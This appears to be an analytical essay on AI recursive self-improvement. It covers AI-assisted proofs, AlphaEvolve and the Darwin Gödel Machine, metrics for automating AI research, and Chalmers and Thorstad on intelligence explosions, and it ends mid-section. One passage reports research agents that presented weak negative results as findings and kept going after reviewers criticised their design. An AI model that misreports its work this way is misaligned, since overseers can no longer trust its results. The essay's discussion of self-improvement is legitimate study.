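The proof could be wrong only through an extraordinary coincidence of bugs. To win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, it must also be published in a peer-reviewed journal and undergo two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

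Other claims have been checked less. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture implies that no efficient method using additions and multiplications exists for calculating the permanent of a grid of numbers. Computers can efficiently calculate the determinant, a similar sum that has both plus and minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims.

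A day later OpenAI published a result about multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, an operation that modern AI uses constantly. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. In October OpenAI had shown that an exponent of 9/4 was enough, and independent mathematicians have since written up and extended that argument, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*. The November paper claims that no method can do better. Its Lean version covers only methods that avoid division, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), and nobody had announced an outside review when it appeared. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun contradicts the paper by claiming that the best exponent is 2, Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

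By 30 November the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least twelve claimed proofs, according to figures Levi cites in the Kommersant column *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson nonetheless assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. That is reasonable when experts have vetted the theorem's Lean statement, but it seems too generous for the other papers, given OpenAI's retractions.

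### What kind of ability the Riemann proof shows

The mathematician Kit Yates expects people to look back on November as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest mental activity (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to prove it.

Alpöge did contribute, though. By his account, he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, thought this showed AI working "more like a tool". The proof is therefore good evidence that a leading mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician has managed alone, but weaker evidence about what Claude could have done without him.

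It is also unclear whether the proof is closer to Vinge's weak or strong superhumanity. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which won by searching much further through the possible moves than a person could. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. On this account, Claude did something people could in principle do, but on a scale they could not manage.

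Alpöge describes at least one step that sounds more like insight than search. The argument uses theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts, so the chain grows without limit as *X* does. Alpöge says this one line will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Until more people understand the proof, nobody can tell how much of it came from such ideas and how much from search.

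### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus had replied to the executives in the summer, before any of these proofs appeared. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (Marcus), he used Good's standard of a machine far beyond any human at all intellectual activities and called the idea that AI had reached it "laughable". As evidence, he cited a bet he had made with Miles Brundage about eighteen months earlier. By his count, current AI could do at most two of its ten tasks.

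A competent adult could do some of the tasks on the list, while others would be the achievement of a lifetime. Besides writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, the tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting published proofs into a form that computers can check.

Marcus's count now looks out of date for at least the last of those tasks. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code, working largely on its own for 11 days. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, though the test's environments are much simpler than most commercial games. The mathematical results may also be relevant to the task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. The mathematician writing in Nautilus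 thinks some of OpenAI's October papers would deserve a Fields Medal, mathematics' equivalent of a Nobel Prize, if they are correct.

His conclusion about Good's standard doesn't depend on the exact count, because failing several tasks is enough to rule a system out. A system that completed all ten would be very general, but it might only match the best people at many of the tasks, and Good required a machine that far surpassed them.

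### Is there a single ladder of intelligence?

Marcus also wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, with more progress on some than on others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter develop this idea in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026). They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs, and that people learn continuously by acting in the world. A language model has no body or needs. It far outperforms people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They conclude that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense.

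This is a good objection to the claim that today's AI has surpassed people in general, and to measures such as "a thousand times the human level", which need a single scale. But some comparisons don't need one. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, she is the better athlete however the judges weight the events. The weights matter only when each competitor wins some events, as people and machines do now. Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, so it makes sense without a single scale.

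A singularity also doesn't require superiority in everything. As in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, superiority in the abilities that drive research would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he includes building better AI in that category.

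Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Some parts of research, like wedding plans, are difficult to test, so the same weakness could slow scientific progress.

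The Nautilus article gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. Its inventors had to notice that many scans were similar and ask whether fewer would be enough. In the article's view, current models would not have known to ask this. A checker can confirm a proof within a day, but it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. If machines outperform people only at the testable parts of research, people will still have to choose the questions, and progress will depend partly on how well and how quickly they choose.

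## What counts as a machine improving itself

Many parts of AI research produce results that are easy to test, such as whether a new training program runs faster than the old one. A machine that outperforms people at this work can help to make better machines, and several companies say this has begun. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, was unimpressed, telling Live Science that people have used tools to improve other tools since "the flint and iron age", and that programmers have done so since the first compilers. He is right that the practice is old, so anyone who thinks something new is happening has to explain what kind of tool-making would count as new.

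### From compilers to successors

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose a programmer thinks of a way to make translated programs run faster and adds it to the compiler's source code. The existing compiler translates the new code into a compiler that produces fast programs but is still slow itself. When this new compiler translates the same code again, the result is fast as well. The program has literally improved itself, but another round changes nothing because the compiler cannot come up with another improvement.

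The table runs from this old practice to full recursive self-improvement.

| Case | What gets better | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler compiles itself | The compiler's speed | Every idea |
| A model writes code that people direct | The software for building models | Goals, designs and review |
| A system rewrites its own tools and prompts | The harness around a model with fixed weights | The model, the test and the search procedure |
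| Agents run whole experiments | Knowledge of how to build models | The problem and the standard of success |
| AI chooses the research and builds its successor | The next model, including its weights | Nothing essential for one generation |
| The successor does the same unaided | Each later model | Nothing essential |

People have less to do in each case, but the process becomes a loop only in the last one, when a system built by AI takes over the work of building AI. Before that, an AI system might choose the research and train a successor without help, but the successor might be better at law and medicine and worse at AI research, and so unable to continue the work.

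Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which a single generation would satisfy. Dario Amodei's November definition is slightly stricter because it also requires the successor to design and develop its own successor.

It can be hard to tell whether people supply anything essential. Imagine an engineer who signs off each new model but never changes or rejects one. The next model would be just as good without her. Now suppose she spends an hour a month choosing which of twenty proposed experiments to run, and chooses far better than the AI would. The loop is still open, even though AI does nearly all the work, measured in hours or lines of code.

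### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for better programs in fields where a computer can score the results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a user describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and usually provides the evaluator, the code that scores each attempt.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to them. One model is fast and covers many ideas, while the other is stronger and makes more insightful suggestions. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve stores the results in a database that it uses to build the next prompt.

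Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several results that Google put to use. A new rule for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It sped up one of the matrix multiplications in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

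Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had improved the training of the models it depends on. The improvement was small, though. Speeding up the operation by 23 per cent saved only 1 per cent of the total training time, so the operation must have taken up about 5 per cent of that time, and even doing it instantly would have saved no more than that. Faster training also makes a model cheaper to train rather than more capable. Google could use the saving for more training and get a better Gemini, and then a better AlphaEvolve, but people would have to decide to do so.

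The models' weights, the evaluator and the evolutionary procedure all stayed fixed while AlphaEvolve searched. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* also reports that chip designers validated the new circuit. Although Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, much of the difficulty had moved to stating the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

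### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) required a test of each change instead of a proof.

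They started with a single coding agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round of the main experiment had five steps:

1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
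3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it is among the best.
5. Agents that run and can still edit code join the archive, and the software discards the rest.

One run lasted 80 rounds over about two weeks. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and began making several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best.

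The comparison most relevant to self-improvement used a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every modification. Its scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that as the agents became better programmers, they also became better at modifying themselves. The archive helped too, because without it the system always built on its latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder.

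The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has a small closed loop, in which each agent can take over the job of the agent that made it. Some agents lose the ability to edit code and have to be discarded, which shows that a system can damage the ability that self-improvement relies on. But the loop covers only the harness. Claude's weights, the tests, and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training programs, but left this for future work because training a model takes so much computing.

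### Its successors in 2026

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher programming score would also be better at improving itself. Later researchers have treated these as separate abilities. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, because an agent that programs well may still produce descendants that perform poorly.

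*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evidence an agent has when it rewrites itself. In earlier systems, an agent typically worked from a single recent failure on one task. The Mendel machine gives the agent comparisons across tasks and lines of descent, so it can look for changes that help generally.

Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent of Polyglot. The system used a newer model, Qwen3.6, so better self-modification can't explain the whole gain over the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 per cent.

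Progress has probably come more from new weights than from new harnesses. According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it within two years. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot produce that kind of progress, because it cannot train a model.

### How much of AI research AI does

AI companies now publish figures on how much of the work of training better models they have handed to AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines entering production that the company can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

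Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Neither the code count nor the poll measures how much faster the research goes.

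Anthropic runs a more controlled comparison with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster. But it is fair to compare the models with each other and with the researcher, because the task was the same. The results are strong evidence that Claude is better than people at this kind of optimisation when someone else has set the goal.

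In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that rates a task's automation from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

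Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes more than a quarter of the research as "driven by" Claude. That wording suggests more initiative than the definition requires, because a person still makes the request that starts each task.

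Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective", and people who rate work from records could easily disagree about whether a person was directing the work closely or just supervising. The rise from February to August is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact percentage is less certain. Epoch AI also notes that its list of tasks comes from the way people do research now, so it could miss progress that AI made in a very different way.

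OpenAI has used a different threshold, an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached this goal. In the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

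By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't measure output either, because an agent that took twice as long to do the same job would raise the figure.

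OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is limited evidence that people direct the work, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence.

### Can AI choose what to do next?

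Anthropic tried to measure research judgment by finding 129 points in real working sessions where a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and recorded what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

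In all these cases, the researcher's choice could have been improved. In 127 other cases, the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. So the models can often do better than a researcher who is going wrong, but the test is no evidence that they choose better overall.

Anthropic had a more impressive result in April, when it asked a team of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem: finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was zero if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the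 problem and the scoring. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The agents did much worse in an outside test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

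The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas similar to the authors', then rejected them using small artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automatic reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

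The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias probably doesn't explain the result, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own harness, and the model failed in much the same ways. Two papers are still a very small sample.

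Anthropic calls its April project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues classify it as a task with an automatic score. That score probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because agents can keep trying until it improves. They are much worse at deciding what evidence would settle a question or when to give up on an approach.

How much this weakness holds AI back depends on how progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work of building better AI without much originality. But most of the failures Kirgis and colleagues observed were in routine judgment, which incremental research also needs. Stronger models released since then might do better. Even so, Amodei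 said at the end of November that full recursive self-improvement did not yet exist.

### Frozen weights and continual learning

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter raise the more basic objection that a model with fixed weights learns nothing from its work. If self-improvement means that a single model gets better through its own work, they are right that such models don't improve themselves.

The usual reply is that the lineage of machines improves, much as a species can adapt even though no animal rewrites its own genes. Good's argument also requires only that machines design better machines, not that any machine change itself.

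The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some direct evidence for this reply. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights were frozen, and then put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both the original harness and the best one the agents had written. The newer model solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one, so the earlier model's work had made a later model far more effective. The benefit was smaller for OpenAI's o3-mini, which rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

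Models have also begun to affect one another's weights. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

The reply is still incomplete, because a series of machines can improve without improving itself. Cars get better from one model to the next, but only because engineers redesign them. A series of AI models improves itself only to the extent that earlier models do the essential work of making later ones. Models with frozen weights could do that work, but the improvement from each Claude to the next doesn't show that they do.

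Nick Bostrom takes a position between the two sides. According to The Week, he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in AI but says it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. This wouldn't necessarily prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself, because an agent can leave notes for later sessions, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves useful changes, and a model's records can help train the next one.

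These substitutes are imperfect. Notes preserve only what someone has put into words, and a researcher who has watched a hundred experiments fail may sense that the next one will fail too without being able to say why. Training the next model on records might pass on more of that judgment, but not until that model is ready. So the lack of continual learning seems more likely to slow recursive self-improvement, or to leave the hardest decisions with people, than to make it impossible.

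Continual learning wouldn't be enough on its own, either. A spam filter can adjust its weights every time a user marks a message as junk, and it may keep getting better for years. It learns from experience in the way Riemer and Peter say language models don't, but it never gets better at designing spam filters.

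## Whether self-improvement would compound into an explosion

If AI systems took over all the essential work of building their successors, progress could keep speeding up, settle at a steady pace or gradually slow to a stop. I. J. Good thought an explosion was certain. The philosopher David Chalmers later divided Good's reasoning into separate premises, so that critics can say which ones they reject.

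### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than anybody, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the cleverest person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, which will lead to AI+ and then to AI++. He expects AI within centuries and each later step within decades of the one before.

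Each step has an exception for what he calls defeaters, which stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A defeater can't be anything that prevents a singularity, because then the argument would show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. He admits that the brain might depend on something no machine can copy, or that evolution might have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck, but he finds neither likely. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought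 it more likely than not before 2100.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. Machine learning, the method behind today's language models, is a better candidate because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. A critic who rejects the step from AI to AI+ would have to claim that human intelligence happens to be near a maximum, or near the limit of what people can build.

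Chalmers uses mathematical induction to argue for the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creators. Because it is also a better designer, it can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such generations are enough.

This step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that when a designer's intelligence rises by some percentage, its ability to design intelligent systems rises by at least as much. He considers this thesis the most promising target for critics. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allowed a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many machines were built.

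Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps whoever has it create systems with more of the same ability. Programming ability could then explode even if intelligence is not a single quantity, and the process could in principle start below the human level. But most people would care about such an explosion only if other abilities rose too. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with programming ability than that happiness would, though a better designer might also be better at designing happy systems.

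Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People or machines might decide not to build a successor, or someone might stop them. The limit on superhuman AI that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 would be one such defeater if the laboratories kept to it. Other defeaters are wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money. Chalmers acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature end when a resource runs out, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+.

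### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes claims about how fast their intelligence would grow afterwards and for how long.

Thorstad finds very little support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers suggests that a modest gain in ability would bring disproportionately large breakthroughs, citing Alan Turing, who helped create the computer when most people could not have designed anything like it. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, and nobody denies that progress can be fast at that stage. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at design.

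The programming version of the argument avoids this confusion, since a model that writes code for training models has an ability its designers also use. But it doesn't address Thorstad's point about timing.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad's most important objection is that the same research effort yields less over time in almost every field. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad thinks the decline happens because the problems get harder, not because the researchers get worse, so he expects AI systems that do research to face it too.

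He is probably right, but this doesn't settle whether self-improvement would compound. A new drug can't do research, so drug companies need more money and scientists as the work gets harder. In automated AI research, the product is a better researcher, so each success increases research effort. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Thorstad notes that some models of an intelligence explosion already include both the growing effort and the increasing difficulty.

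If AI made nine-tenths of a job instantaneous and left the rest at its old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build, and any one of them could hold up the rest. Such bottlenecks are a strong objection to unlimited acceleration but a weaker one to a large, limited speedup, because research that went ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

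**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes the chips overheat. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to them. Even if growth eventually stops, it might first take machines far beyond people. Software could also improve without better chips, although Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible.

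**Ability grows more slowly than its inputs.** Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that computing power grew exponentially in each field while performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

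This result depends on how people measure performance. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' ratings. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers recognised more generally that any measure on which intelligence explodes has a logarithmic version on which it doesn't. It is better to ask how much faster research goes when the systems doing it improve.

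Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who predicts machines a thousand times more intelligent than people, but the much weaker prediction that AI research will go several times faster for a few years needs less evidence.

### A formula for the dispute

Economists use a simple model to compare growing research effort with growing difficulty. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Writing ^ for a power, the model is:

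d*S*/d*t* = *c* · *E*^λ · *S*^(1 − β)

The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate that the same effort produces by about 29 per cent.

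Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *S*. Putting *S* in place of *E* gives:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* · *S*^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *S* shows that the percentage growth rate is *c* · *S*^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. It stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. The growth rate therefore rises exactly when *r* = λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than 1.

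When *r* is greater than 1, the equation has the solution

*S* = *S*₀ · (1 − *t*/*T*)^(−1/(λ − β))

where *S*₀ is the starting level and *T* = 1/((λ − β) · *c* · *S*₀^(λ − β)). As *t* approaches *T*, the first bracket shrinks to zero, and because its exponent is negative, *S* goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and *S* is finite on every date. When *r* is less than 1, software keeps improving, but more slowly than any exponential.

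Doubling times make the difference easier to see. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | *r* | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 0.54 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | None | 1 year | 10 years |
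| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 2.5 years | 16.7 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years, so it must stop applying before then. For the first few years, an observer would have trouble telling an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 1.

The starting pace matters too. If the first doubling took two months instead of a year, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long. Even with *r* at 0.8, software would then improve a thousandfold in under three years. That would be very fast progress, but not an explosion, because each doubling would take longer than the last.

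*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the number is above 1. The number also doesn't have to cross 1 at any particular level of ability, so a benchmark score alone cannot show that an explosion has begun.

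Chalmers's argument corresponds to an *r* of 1 if each generation is 10 per cent better than the last and takes equally long to build. To get faster growth, he adds that later designers will run on faster hardware. He quotes an early argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Machines that had just matched people would complete the first doubling in two years. Running twice as fast, they would need only one year of calendar time for the next, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But this argument depends on chips continuing to improve, while the formula assumes fixed hardware.

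In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes the same contest as a fraction, with the design effort that goes into improving a system on the top and "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement, on the bottom. He suggests several ways recalcitrance could stay low, such as training a system on much larger collections of text. Thorstad thinks some of them could plausibly produce quick early gains but sees no reason to think the gains would continue until superintelligence.

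### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from the period when people did the research. In the model, software grows at a steady rate only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. This makes *r* the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method for the research group Forethought. They measured software progress partly by how much less computing a program needs to get the same result. Image-recognition programs, for example, needed an eighteenth as much computing to run in 2017 as in 2012, so their efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They measured effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number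 of researchers had grown, which puts *r* above 1. If so, the first systems to automate AI research fully could produce much better ones within months, even without new chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research effort more broadly, including the computing that companies use for experiments and for running AI researchers, and weights each input by its share of spending. In its rough calculation, software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so *r* is 1, exactly on the boundary.

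Small changes in the data would move it to either side. The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which measured only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates by Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and by Ho for Epoch AI in 2026 cover the whole process of building a model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining had improved much faster for the largest models than for small ones. The table shows what each estimate implies if effort triples every year.

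| Estimate | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, whole process | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software isn't keeping up, *r* is lower than in the table. Cunningham and colleagues leave the growth in AI coding out of their calculation because they think companies still spend relatively little on such coding and because their figure for software progress dates from 2024. No company publishes the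 spending figures that would show how fast total effort is growing.

### Are chips for experiments the bottleneck?

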